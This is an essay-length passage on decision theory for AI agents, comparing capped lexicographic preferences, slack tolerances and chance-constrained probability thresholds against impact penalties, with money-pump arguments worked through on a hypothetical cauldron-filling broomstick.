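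*Value and Unacceptable Risk* discusses a version of this objection by the philosopher Larry Temkin, who imagines a series of incomes that falls from over a million dollars a year to nothing in steps of one dollar. Temkin thinks that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar can always make up for a small risk of losing one, but that no chance of gaining a dollar can make up for a risk of losing everything. These intuitions conflict if we keep the other three axioms. If each dollar lost is only finitely many times as bad as the one before, then losing them all is also only finitely many times as bad as losing the first, and some chance of an extra dollar is enough to make up for the risk. The capped agent avoids the contradiction because it gives strict priority to avoiding any shortfall of water, even a single drop.

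### Is this exploitation?

To turn these cases into an argument, Gustafsson needs a principle that the agent violates. For ordinary money pumps, he uses the Principle of Unexploitability. It applies when an agent knows what decision problem it faces and would keep X by refusing all offers. Suppose X⁻ is the same as X except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. Under the principle, if the agent prefers X to X⁻, it must not follow a plan that gives it X⁻.

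Unlike the ordinary principle, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability requires X⁻ to be worse than X by a fixed amount, and the plan it forbids only has to be arbitrarily likely to result in X⁻. Gustafsson asks whether it is as plausible as the ordinary principle and answers "Maybe not", though he still finds it compelling. He calls the result almost a money-pump argument. He needs the stronger principle because the ordinary one can't establish continuity. His example is Stochastic Leximin, a rule that prefers whichever lottery makes the worst outcome less likely and moves up to the next-worst outcome only if there is a tie. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and nobody can pump it to a sure loss.

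The change from "certain" to "arbitrarily likely" is significant. An ordinary pump leaves its victim with prospects that it ranks below what it had, but the broomstick prefers its new prospects when it takes the ticket, because it gains some chance of a full cauldron and values that chance more than avoiding a unit of impact. The neighbour also takes on a real obligation, even if he will almost certainly never have to meet it. An insurer does the same when it covers a very unlikely event, and we don't usually say that it exploits its customers unless the premium is far too high. Whether a one-in-a-billion chance of success justifies a unit of impact depends on how much success is worth, which is what the two sides disagree about.

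The argument comes close to assuming what it sets out to prove. Suppose an agent satisfies the other three axioms but violates the limit principle by buying tickets. It prefers X to X⁻, but there is some prize A such that it prefers every mixture of A and X⁻ to X. These preferences violate continuity. Gustafsson's derivation goes in the other direction, from violations of continuity to violations of the principle, so the two requirements are nearly equivalent for these agents. The principle can still persuade people who have no opinion about mixtures of lotteries, since some of them will feel that an agent who digs a ditch for a one-in-a-billion ticket has made a mistake. But anyone who has thought about continuity and rejected it will reject the principle for the same reason.

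The principle also does not rule out any single purchase. A maximiser that gives expected capped value a weight of 2 billion against impact also buys the one-in-a-billion ticket, so the neighbour gets his ditch on the same terms. Yet this maximiser satisfies all four axioms, and Gustafsson has no objection to its rationality. The capped agent differs only in that it keeps buying however small the chance is.

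Gustafsson considers the objection that paying might be reasonable if the agent prefers A to C by an infinite amount. He replies that such an agent should be willing to pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of A, which "seems fanatic". The capped agent is willing to do this. But Gustafsson adds in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may be precisely what could justify such behaviour, and concludes that his argument seems compelling for agents without rationally permitted infinite differences. The capped agent has an infinite difference by design, so we need an independent reason to think that its values are irrational, and the near-pumps don't provide one.

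*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a post about loops of trades, raises the more practical objection that arbitrarily small payments and probabilities need not exist. Offering a lottery requires a physical method of producing an event with the right probability. A minimum payment doesn't help the capped agent, because the neighbour's price is fixed and can be large. A minimum probability does strictly block the limit, but the neighbour can still run his scheme with a coin, since thirty tosses all come up heads about once in a billion attempts. The objection wouldn't trouble Gustafsson anyway, because he assumes that if some possible situation forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then its preferences are irrational in every situation. An engineer has less reason to accept that assumption, and should care more about which offers an agent will actually meet.

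### Are the agent's choices dominated?

The agent never chooses a dominated option, if we count only what it cares about, which is capped value and impact. If an alternative had at least as high an expected capped value and no more expected impact, and was strictly better on either, the agent would have preferred it. The same is true of an alternative that is at least as good in every circumstance and better in one that has positive probability, because it is also at least as good on both averages and strictly better on at least one.

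The designer may care about value above the cap, which the agent ignores. Mickey set the cap at 90% because that was good enough, but he might still prefer a full cauldron. Suppose the broomstick can leave the cauldron 90% or 100% full, with an impact of 2 either way. Both options have a capped value of 0.9, so the broomstick is indifferent and may leave the cauldron only 90% full. For Mickey this is a dominated choice, since he loses a tenth of a cauldron and gains nothing. The neighbour could also take that tenth, and the broomstick would let him as long as the impact stayed the same.

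A third tie-breaker removes this waste. The agent compares options by

E[min(u, c)], then by lower E[impact], then by higher E[u],

where u is the uncapped value. If an alternative is at least as good in every circumstance on both water and impact, and strictly better in some circumstance that has positive probability, then it wins at one of the three steps. The new vector (min(u, c), −impact, u) is still linear in probabilities, so the argument against money pumps applies as before.

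The agent can still choose an option with less expected water. Suppose one option leaves the cauldron 90% full for certain, and another leaves it 100% or 85% full with equal probability, at the same impact. The second has the higher expected level, 92.5% against 90%, but its expected capped value is only 0.875 against 0.9, so the agent takes the first. This choice isn't dominated, because the first option leaves more water whenever the second would have left the cauldron 85% full. The agent accepts less water on average in return for reliability, which is a large part of the cap's purpose.

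Adding the third goal carries some risk if u has no upper limit. Among options that tie on capped value and impact, an agent that makes paperclips would choose the one with the most paperclips. Making more paperclips normally disturbs the world more, so ties should be rare. But if the impact measure misses some way of making paperclips, the agent has a reason to make them that way without limit. A designer who doesn't need anything above the cap may prefer to leave out the third goal and accept the waste.

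### Does any coherence theorem rule out strict priorities?

Thornley disputes the claim that any agent without a utility function will pursue dominated strategies. A theorem that proved this claim would be a "coherence theorem". The best-known popular statement of the claim is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay written for Arbital. It works through situations in which an agent does worse because it lacks a real-valued utility function, and presents this as a general truth. Lexicographic preferences are a difficult case for the claim, and readers discussing the essay on a forum asked whether any coherence theorem excludes them.

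One participant tried to construct a case against agents with strictly ranked goals. At any time t between 0 and 1, the agent can say "stop", and it then receives nothing with probability t and a prize worth 1 + t on its first goal with probability 1 − t. An agent that always waits a little longer for a bigger prize reaches t = 1 and gets nothing. But the expected prize is (1 − t)(1 + t) = 1 − t², which falls as t increases, so the agent says "stop" at once, as the participant then conceded.

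The strongest argument on the permissive side treats lexicographic preferences as the limit of ordinary ones as the weight on the first goal grows. Limits don't always keep the properties of what approaches them, and this one loses continuity, but the argument can be made exact for money pumps. A finite decision tree contains finitely many plans, so a large enough weight makes an ordinary maximiser agree with the capped agent at every point in the tree. Nobody can pump the maximiser there, so nobody can pump the capped agent either. This reasoning doesn't cover limit exploitation, which involves an infinite family of trees, one for each value of q, because no single weight works for all of them.

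The best argument against strictly ranked goals is that the second goal rarely matters, because uncertain options rarely tie exactly on the first. Thinking about impact also takes time and computing power that the agent could have used for the task. The agent would therefore do better by its own standards to turn itself into one that ignores impact altogether, so its lexicographic preferences would be coherent but have no practical effect. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the second goal as a safety measure, but it doesn't involve exploitation. It also isn't a coherence theorem, because the agent that ignores impact is still pursuing the original agent's goals in the order it ranked them.

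Part of the disagreement comes from reading older claims as stronger than they are. *Money pumping*, an online post about the axioms of expected utility, claims that an agent is vulnerable only to the extent that it deviates from those axioms. Taken literally, this means that a pump requires some deviation, but it leaves open whether every deviation is enough. The post treats continuity as a technical assumption. When a reader asked why discontinuous preferences should make an agent vulnerable, the post's author replied that violating independence is enough for a weak kind of pump, even without continuity. That doesn't answer the question for an agent that satisfies independence.

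A more useful test, posed as a homework exercise in the debate around *There are no coherence theorems*, is to take an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility and work out how to pump money from it, or how to offer it money that it would pass up. If impact is bounded and the agent foresees a finite tree of offers, nobody can do either to the capped agent, because it always follows the plan it ranks highest. Much of that debate concerns completeness, but that dispute doesn't affect whether the capped agent can be exploited, because its preferences are complete.

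Russell finds the case for his strengthened independence principle strong and the case for continuity much weaker. He thinks continuity may be just a convenient simplification. If he is right, his theorem suggests that coherence requires an agent to have bounded utilities and to average them over the possible outcomes, but allows it to compare them in strict order of priority.

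## How much will it sacrifice for a tiny gain in its first goal?

An agent that nobody can money-pump may still sacrifice an absurd amount for a tiny gain. Limit exploitation relies on a neighbour who offers the capped lexicographic agent tiny increases in its chance of success, each in return for a fixed sacrifice. But the agent will make such sacrifices without a neighbour whenever a little more effort makes success a little more likely.

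### Twenty units for less than one in a million

Suppose the broomstick has filled the cauldron and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has failed. Each extra check or bucket halves that chance and adds 1 unit of impact. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, then after n purchases

expected capped value = 1 − 0.000001 × (1/2)ⁿ, and impact = n.

After 20 purchases, the broomstick's chance of failure is just under one in a trillion. It has caused 20 units of impact to raise its chance of success by slightly less than one in a million. It still makes the twenty-first purchase, even though no number of further purchases could raise that chance by another trillionth.

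Each purchase raises expected capped value, so it is an improvement by the broomstick's own standards. The broomstick also prefers making all twenty purchases to making none. It therefore has no reason to regret them, unlike the victim of a money pump, which can look back and see that it should have refused every offer.

A maximiser that weights success a billion times as heavily as impact would stop after nine purchases, because the tenth gains less than a billionth. With a weight of a trillion, it would stop after nineteen. Even with such extreme weights, the maximiser stops buying fairly soon, whereas an agent that gives success strict priority never stops.

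If the broomstick can go on buying without limit, one more purchase is always better, so no plan satisfies an instruction to choose the best one. If it could somehow complete infinitely many purchases, it would prefer that to any finite number, at infinite impact. In practice it runs out of something first, such as time or water. With the means for 10,000 purchases it makes 10,000, so a more capable agent does more damage to fill the same cauldron.

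Rounding in computer arithmetic might happen to stop the agent sooner. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a probability less than about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ below 1 rounds to 1. An agent that stored its chance of success this way would stop after the thirty-fifth purchase, when the stored value rounded to 1. If it stored its chance of failure instead, it would make more than a thousand purchases before that value rounded to zero.

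### Why exact ties are so rare

Impact affects the choice only when two options have exactly the same expected capped value. An agent that estimates its chances from camera images, the weight of a bucket and the reliability of its own memory will almost never find two such options. If it did, it could usually break the tie by looking at the cauldron for another second.

Even options that seem to differ only in ways unrelated to the task may not tie. Flooding the street as well as the workshop, for instance, seems irrelevant to filling the cauldron, but an agent that never gives a matter of fact a probability of exactly 0 can't rule out an effect. Water in the street might keep away a visitor who would have knocked the cauldron over, or it might bring an angry neighbour to the door. If the first possibility seems even slightly more likely than the second, the broomstick floods the street.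 It considers impact only if the two effects cancel exactly.

### Huemer's three answers

Moral philosophers discuss the same problem under the name of lexical priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what people who give one consideration strict priority should do when they aren't sure that it applies. One of his examples is a view of Derek Parfit's, on which the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, outweighs any quantity of lesser goods. A donor who holds this view can give to a poverty charity, which will certainly help many people whose lives are barely worth living, or to an art school, which has a probability p of producing a masterpiece. Huemer considers three answers:

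- Zero risk tolerance: the donor supports the art school whenever p is above 0. Since almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training, all charitable money should go to the arts.
- Maximal risk tolerance: the art school takes priority only when p is exactly 1. That never happens, so the priority makes no difference to anything.
- A risk threshold: the art school takes priority when p exceeds some value t between 0 and 1.

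Huemer shows that under the threshold, which seems a sensible compromise, two gifts can each be wrong on their own but required together. Suppose the donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 and have a probability slightly below the threshold t of producing a masterpiece. Supporting only one artist is a mistake, because the poverty charity would do more good with the money. But supporting both raises the probability of at least one masterpiece above t, so the donor ought to support both.

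One reply is to apply the threshold to all the agent's actions together, not to each one separately. Huemer tests this on an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold t, millions of trials will take the total risk far above t, so the ban rules out almost any criminal justice system. If each jury counts only its own convictions, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty to convict in its next case, while a new jury would need 95%.

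Another reply limits the risk to each individual. With a limit of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But he may destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk.

The capped agent follows zero risk tolerance, with the full cauldron in place of the masterpiece. Huemer objects that this makes a theory absurdly demanding. A moral absolutist could accept those demands, but a designer can't, because the second goal was meant to affect what the agent does. Huemer's solution is to drop strict priority. If a consideration has a finite weight W when it certainly applies, it has a weight of p × W when it applies with probability p. This makes the broomstick a weighted maximiser, which stops after nine or nineteen purchases.

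### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Philosophers call an agent fanatical if it will give up almost anything for a tiny chance of something it values more. Smith (2025) gives an example in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. If saving a life takes strict priority over relieving headaches, and a short drive to the pharmacy has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone, then nobody may drive there to buy painkillers for their friends, however many friends have headaches.

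The obvious repair is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) lists versions of this idea going back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends strict priorities against critics such as Huemer. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) illustrates the defence with an official who may raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, where pedestrians' safety has strict priority over passengers' satisfaction. If she raises the limit, pedestrians have a 0.001 chance of being careless, with a safety score of −1,000. If she keeps it, they have a 0.45 chance of being careless, with a score of −2. The expected safety score is −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so under strict priority she should keep it.

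Lee-Stronach lets the official ignore any possibility that is sufficiently less probable than the most likely one, for example by odds of 1 to 99. She then ignores the small chance of carelessness under a higher limit, so the expected safety score for raising the limit rises to 0, and she raises it. If the broomstick uses the same rule, it ignores a one-in-a-million failure from the start, so all its plans tie on the first goal and it buys nothing.

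This solves the halving problem, but it also makes the official switch to the option with the worse expected score for pedestrians, because she no longer counts the disaster that made it worse.

The rule is also harder to justify for machines than for people. Lee-Stronach argues that the right cut-off is the one that produces the most expected moral value when followed as a policy, with passenger satisfaction only breaking ties between cut-offs. People have limited time and judgement, so they do better if they don't consider every far-fetched danger. But a machine with computing power to spare loses little by considering them. Its best cut-off would therefore be lower, and as the cut-off falls, the broomstick goes back to sacrificing its second goal for tiny gains in its first. Lee-Stronach allows an exception for ideal agents in ideal situations, and the agents that worry safety researchers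 are the closest to that description.

Smith raises another difficulty, that the rule depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose my friend takes a random pill from a pile of 100 million, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and we ignore any outcome with a probability below two in 100 million. If "my friend gets a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is ten in 100 million, so we count it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 100 million, so we ignore them all. If we also separate the painkillers, we ignore every outcome and have nothing left to calculate with. Using odds, as Lee-Stronach does, avoids this last problem because we always keep the most likely outcome, but Smith proves that finer divisions can still change which other outcomes we keep.

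Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, so that risk can be ignored and the friend gets the painkillers. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, because every pill is an equally normal pick. So nobody may hand over a pill from the pile, even if only one in a billion is poisoned. Dividing outcomes more finely doesn't get around this rule, but Smith admits that the rule could lead someone to ignore an outcome that is abnormal but probable.

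Smith's rule would get rid of many of the broomstick's pointless checks, because a cauldron that looks full but is empty needs explaining. It wouldn't stop the broomstick from buying lottery tickets. If a ticket wins when thirty coin tosses all come up heads, that result needs no more explanation than any other sequence of thirty tosses, so the broomstick can't ignore that possibility and will still pay any price for the ticket.

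### Measuring the first goal coarsely

Exact ties become common if the agent measures its first goal coarsely. Barrington proposes an AI that puts a duty, such as not killing, first and the value of consequences second. It calculates the expected violation of the duty for each act, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of a number that depends on the context, and breaks ties by expected value. Since it rounds the expected violation rather than the probability of one, it can still distinguish a small risk of killing a billion people from the same risk of killing one.

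How well this works for the broomstick depends on how coarsely it rounds. Three of its original options were filling the cauldron once (0.96 chance of success, impact 2), checking and topping up (0.99, impact 5) and flooding the workshop (0.9999, impact 100). If it rounds the chance of success to the nearest 0.01, only flooding rounds to 1, so it floods the workshop. If it rounds to the nearest 0.05, topping up and flooding both round to 1, so it checks and tops up. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1, all three options tie, so it fills the cauldron once. At all three settings, it makes none of the one-in-a-million purchases.

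But the agent will still make unlimited sacrifices for a tiny gain that crosses a rounding boundary. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, a chance of 0.974999 counts as 0.95 and a chance of 0.975001 counts as 1, so the broomstick would flood the whole town to raise its chance from the first to the second. Barrington thinks there should be a jump somewhere, because an agent that always let enough value justify extra risk would just be maximising expected value. That is a fair defence of absolutism, but it doesn't remove the danger to the town.

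Rounding also breaks independence. In Barrington's illustration, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills Amber, and not pulling it lets many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Ronnie's 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger, though he will probably save nobody. Yet if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid it, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he should pull the trigger when he doesn't know whether chamber 1 is loaded, even though he shouldn't if he knew either way.

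Barrington replies that absolutists don't judge acts only by their outcomes, so losing value for the sake of a duty doesn't make them worse off by their own standards. This reply doesn't apply to the broomstick, which has no duties and whose only goals are to fill the cauldron and keep its impact low. The proof that the capped agent can't be money-pumped also doesn't apply to an agent that rounds its scores, because rounded scores don't average correctly over chance events.

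### Priority without fanaticism

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that orthodox expected utility theory is enough to answer the critics of moral absolutism. This may sound impossible when the theory rules out strict priorities, but it only rules them out under risk. It leaves room for an agent that would never trade a certain success for any reduction in impact and is still sensible about small chances. For the broomstick, one such utility function is

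u = s − 0.5 × i/(i + 100),

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and i is impact. The second term never reaches 0.5, so a certain full cauldron beats a certain empty one whatever the impact. But the first unit of impact costs about 0.005, which is far more than a gain of one in a million is worth. Offered the choice between filling once, checking and flooding, this broomstick checks.

This seems the best reply for anyone whose belief in strict priorities comes from thinking about outcomes that are certain, as most such beliefs do. It has two drawbacks as a design. First, a gain of 0.5 or more in the probability of success still justifies unlimited impact. Second, each unit of impact counts for less than the one before, so an agent that has already done great damage has little reason to avoid doing more. Once the broomstick has caused about 9,900 units of damage, halving a one-in-a-million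 risk becomes worth another unit.

### A tolerance for small differences

Perhaps the agent could keep its two goals in order and simply overlook small differences in the first. Suppose it treats two chances of success as equal if they differ by no more than 0.007, and then takes the option with less impact. It has three ways to do the job:

| Option | P(success) | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.960 | 3 |
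| Standard | 0.955 | 2 |
| Brief | 0.950 | 1 |

Standard beats Thorough because their chances differ by only 0.005 and Standard has less impact. Brief beats Standard for the same reason. But Thorough beats Brief, because their chances differ by 0.010, which is more than the tolerance. The preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no favourite among the three.

The coffee drinker in *Money-Pump Arguments* has the same problem, because they take the cup with less sugar whenever two cups taste the same. An ordinary money pump works on the broomstick, which trades Thorough for Standard and Standard for Brief, then digs the neighbour a ditch to get Thorough back.

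Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, which asks for payment at the start, works even on a broomstick with foresight. The broomstick has Thorough, and knows that the neighbour will make up to three offers:

1. It can dig a ditch, which adds 1 unit of impact, and keep Thorough with no further offers.
2. If it refuses, it can swap Thorough for Brief, again with no further offers.
3. If it refuses that too, it can swap Thorough for Standard or keep Thorough for nothing.

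The broomstick reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take Standard. At the offer before that, it is therefore choosing between Brief and Standard, and it would take Brief. So at the start it is choosing between Brief and Thorough with a ditch. Their chances of success differ by 0.010, so it digs the ditch, although it could have kept Thorough without one by refusing every offer. It gains nothing from the ditch, whereas the capped agent at least gets a tiny gain for its excessive impact. The ditch can be as large as the neighbour likes, because the broomstick ignores impact when the difference in success exceeds the tolerance.

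### Slack below the best option

Planning researchers usually measure the tolerance from the best option available and call it slack. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced it for semi-autonomous driving, because a strict order of goals can be too rigid to allow a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein later used slack to reduce the side effects of agents whose models of the world leave things out. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal definition. If J(π) is the score of policy π on the first goal and ε is the slack, the agent keeps every policy for which

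max J − J(π) ≤ ε,

where max J is the best score that any available policy achieves. It then chooses among these by the next goal.

With a slack of 0.007 and all three options available, the broomstick keeps those with at least a 0.953 chance of success, Thorough and Standard, and picks Standard. This avoids cycles because it compares every option with the same best one. But removing an option it wasn't going to take can still change its choice. If Thorough becomes unavailable, the best chance falls to 0.955, so Brief qualifies and the broomstick switches to it.

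Slack can protect the broomstick from the Upfront Money Pump. If the broomstick considers every plan still open to it at each offer, Thorough remains available, so it refuses the ditch, refuses Brief and accepts Standard. It does less well when better options disappear. Suppose it starts with a 0.96 chance of success and an impact of 100, and each swap irreversibly lowers the chance by 0.005 and the impact by 1. If it recalculates slack from the remaining options each time, it accepts every swap, and after forty swaps its chance of success is 0.76, a result it would have rejected at the start. An agent that chooses a complete policy at the outset, as in the formal definition, and then sticks to it avoids this decline.

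Menu dependence matters for safety because adding an extreme option can raise the chance of success that every other option needs to be acceptable. With a slack of 0.007, a broomstick that can only fill once or check and top up will check, at an impact of 5. If it can also flood the workshop, with a 0.9999 chance of success, checking is no longer close enough to the best option, so it floods. A larger slack prevents this because no option can have a better chance than 1, so a slack of 0.04 makes a 0.96 chance acceptable on every menu. The designer then has to accept that the agent may settle for a 0.46 chance when the best available is only 0.5.

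## What changes when the threshold is a required probability of success?

A threshold set by slack depends on the best option on the menu. The probability-threshold agent instead has a fixed requirement t, and it compares options that reach t only by their impact. This change stops the endless purchases but also removes the agent's protection against money pumps.

### A rule that holds almost all the time

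Requirements of this kind come from industrial planning. In the 1950s, Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the first model treated the weather as an opponent who knew the company's plans and wanted to ruin them, which was unrealistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would make that impossible, and the company had already run short several times. The planners therefore treated the policy as a rule that should hold "almost all, but not all, the time". Charnes and Cooper presented the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Their 1963 paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, uses Simon's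 word "satisficing" in its title.

In slightly simplified notation, the problem is to choose a decision rule x that

minimises E[f(x(b), b)] subject to P(g(x(b), b) ≥ 0) ≥ α.

Here b stands for everything uncertain, such as the weather, and x(b) is the planner's action under the rule when b happens. The planner tries to minimise the function f, g is at least zero when the plan meets the requirement, and α is the required probability. For the broomstick, f is impact, g is the water level minus 90%, and α is t.

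Suppose the broomstick has poured its water and thinks there is a 40% chance that the cauldron still isn't full enough. Each check halves that chance and adds 1 unit of impact, so after n checks

P(success) = 1 − 0.4 × (1/2)ⁿ.

With t = 0.95, the broomstick makes three checks and stops. A fourth would raise its chance of success to 0.975, but it has already met its primary objective, so the check would only add impact. With t = 0.999999, it makes nineteen checks. In both cases the number depends on t and on how well the checks work, so a broomstick that could make 10,000 checks makes no more than one that could make twenty.

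This only works if the agent can reach the threshold. Suppose there is a 6% chance that the cauldron has a crack that no check can find. The probability of success then stays below 0.94 however many checks the broomstick makes. No plan qualifies, so the fallback rule tells the broomstick to maximise its chance of success, and it keeps checking until it runs out of resources. A designer could replace the fallback with "do nothing and tell Mickey", which is safer but leaves the cauldron empty whenever t is set slightly too high.

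### An exchange rate that nobody chose

The threshold doesn't specify how much impact a given amount of success is worth, but it implies an answer in each situation. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to move the constraint into the score and minimise

E[impact] + λ × (t − P(success)),

where the number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, has to be just large enough for the solution to satisfy the constraint. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that one can think of the best multipliers as conversion factors for merging several rewards into one. For the broomstick, λ is the number of units of impact that it pays, at the margin, for a unit of success.

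We can calculate this rate if we let the broomstick make fractions of a check. Let k be the impact of a full check. When the chance of failure is f, checking reduces it at a rate of f × ln 2 per check, so a unit of success costs k/(f × ln 2) at the margin. The broomstick stops when f = 1 − t, which gives

λ = k / ((1 − t) × ln 2).

With k = 1 and t = 0.95, λ is about 29. Raising t to 0.99 raises λ to 144, which seems reasonable, since a designer who asks for more reliability presumably cares more about success. But λ can also change while Mickey's opinion of how much a full cauldron matters stays the same. With t at 0.95, λ is 289 if the broomstick has only clumsy tools and each check adds 10 units of impact (k = 10), and 0.29 if each check adds 0.01. If rain has already filled the cauldron with a probability of 0.96, λ is zero, because the broomstick would accept no extra impact to make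 success more likely.

### Constraint, penalty and strict priority compared

An agent with an impact penalty trades success against impact at a fixed rate and lets its probability of success vary. The table shows how many checks each of three broomsticks makes, starting from a 40% chance of failure. The penalty agent maximises 30 × P(success) − E[impact], and the agent with strict priority always puts success before impact.

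| Impact of each check | Constraint, t = 0.95 | Penalty, λ = 30 | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | no limit |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | no limit |

When checks have almost no impact, the penalty agent makes ten and reaches a 0.9996 chance of success, while the constrained agent leaves a 5% risk of failure that another 0.07 units of impact would have nearly eliminated. When each check has a large impact, the penalty agent makes none and accepts a 40% chance of failure. The constrained agent still makes three, and would do so even if each added a million units of impact, because below the threshold it gives success strict priority over low impact, as the capped agent does.

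So the constraint is better when the designer knows how reliable the result has to be and is confident that reaching that reliability won't be very harmful. The penalty is better when the designer can judge how much harm a success is worth. Strict priority for the task is hard to recommend in any of the three rows.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares the same three methods on a path to a target, where the shorter route crosses an unsafe region. Safety comes first and path length second, the reverse of the broomstick's order. With strict priority, the agent goes all the way round the region. With the penalty in the example, it takes a shorter path that is partly unsafe. With a constraint, which path it takes depends on how much risk the designer allows, and at zero allowed risk it goes round, as under strict priority. The broomstick's threshold also becomes strict priority at t = 1, because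 every increase in the probability of success then counts, while at t = 0 the agent does nothing.

### Why independence fails

At any threshold between these extremes, the agent can violate independence. Suppose t = 0.95 and the broomstick might fill the cauldron by diverting a stream (A) or emptying a rain barrel into it (B), or might find that the villagers have already filled it (C).

| Option | P(success) | E[impact] |
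|---|---|---|
| A: divert the stream | 1 | 10 |
| B: use the rain barrel | 0.90 | 1 |
| C: already full | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip between A and C | 1 | 5 |
| Fair coin flip between B and C | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The broomstick prefers A to B because B falls short of the threshold. Independence then requires it to prefer the flip between A and C to the flip between B and C, since both flips give the same chance of C. But both flips reach 0.95, and the flip between B and C has a tenth of the impact, so the broomstick prefers it.

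The preference reverses because B falls short of the required probability of success by 0.05 and C exceeds it by 0.05, so an even mixture of the two meets the requirement exactly. If the chance of B were more than a half, the mixture would fall short and the broomstick would prefer to mix A with C.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a similar reversal for agents that maximise one expected reward while keeping another from going below zero. The agent prefers a lottery that satisfies the constraint to one that doesn't. When each lottery is mixed equally with a third outcome, both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the agent prefers the mixture containing the lottery it had rejected, because that mixture has the higher main reward.

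The reversal can look sensible. Suppose the well is frozen on 4% of mornings, and filling the cauldron then has an impact of 500 instead of 2. A broomstick that gives up on frozen mornings still succeeds 96% of the time, and its expected impact is 1.92, compared with 21.92 if it filled the cauldron every morning. An oil company that plans to run short only in the worst weather does much the same. Charnes and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, solving a chance-constrained problem amounts to choosing the set of circumstances in which the requirement will hold, so planners can abandon those in which meeting it would be most expensive.

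The broomstick planned to give up if it saw ice. But if, after seeing the ice, it requires at least a 95% chance of success on that particular morning, it can't give up and has to fill the cauldron at an impact of 500. Charnes and colleagues distinguish the two versions of the constraint that lead to these different choices. The planner either calculates the total probability of success over everything that might happen or recalculates it given what has already happened. An agent that plans by the total probability and later acts on the recalculated one will not carry out its own plans.

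### Paying to be spared an offer

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, from *Money-Pump Arguments*, exploits this mismatch. In the broomstick version, a fair coin decides overnight whether the villagers fill the cauldron (C) or leave the broomstick with only the rain barrel (B). The neighbour controls the gate to the stream, so the broomstick can get A only through him. The broomstick knows in advance everything that follows.

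1. In the evening, the neighbour asks for a ditch, which adds 0.1 units of impact. In return, he promises to keep the gate shut whatever happens.
2. If the broomstick refuses, the coin decides between B and C. If the result is C, the neighbour makes no more offers.
3. If the result is B, he offers to open the gate, which would let the broomstick swap B for A.

The broomstick starts by considering the last offer. By then only A and B are left, and B's chance of success is below 0.95, so it would accept the swap. Refusing to dig the ditch therefore leads to the flip between A and C, which has a success probability of 1 and an expected impact of 5. Digging it leads to the flip between B and C, which has a success probability of 0.95 and an expected impact of 0.6. The broomstick digs because both options meet the threshold and digging has the lower expected impact.

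The broomstick could have refused both offers and got the flip between B and C, with an impact of only 0.5 and the same chance of a full cauldron. However the coin lands, the ditch leaves it 0.1 units worse off than that plan and no better in any respect. In effect, the broomstick accepts this loss to prevent an offer that it could have declined. Its choice is dominated, and this is a genuine money pump.

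The ditch can also be much bigger. The broomstick will accept any added impact below 4.5, which is half the difference in impact between A and B. If diverting the stream had an impact of 1,000, the broomstick would accept anything below 499.5. The scheme needs only a chance event and a reliable but disruptive way of doing the job, not tiny probabilities or infinite sequences, so it is a more practical worry than anything the neighbour could do to the capped agent.

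The argument assumes that the broomstick applies its threshold afresh at every choice. The general principle, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Suppose the broomstick instead counted the success it would have had if the coin had landed the other way. It would then stay with the barrel in the morning and have no reason to dig the ditch in the evening. Gustafsson rejects this sort of escape because the agent would act against its own preferences at the moment of choice.

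The neighbour's scheme also depends on digging adding impact without making success less likely. The flip between B and C has exactly the required probability of success, so if digging lowered it even slightly, the flip would fall below the threshold and the broomstick would refuse. This part of the protection is fragile, because if the barrel worked with probability 0.92, the flip would have a 0.96 chance of success, and the neighbour could lower that chance by up to 0.01 as well as adding impact.

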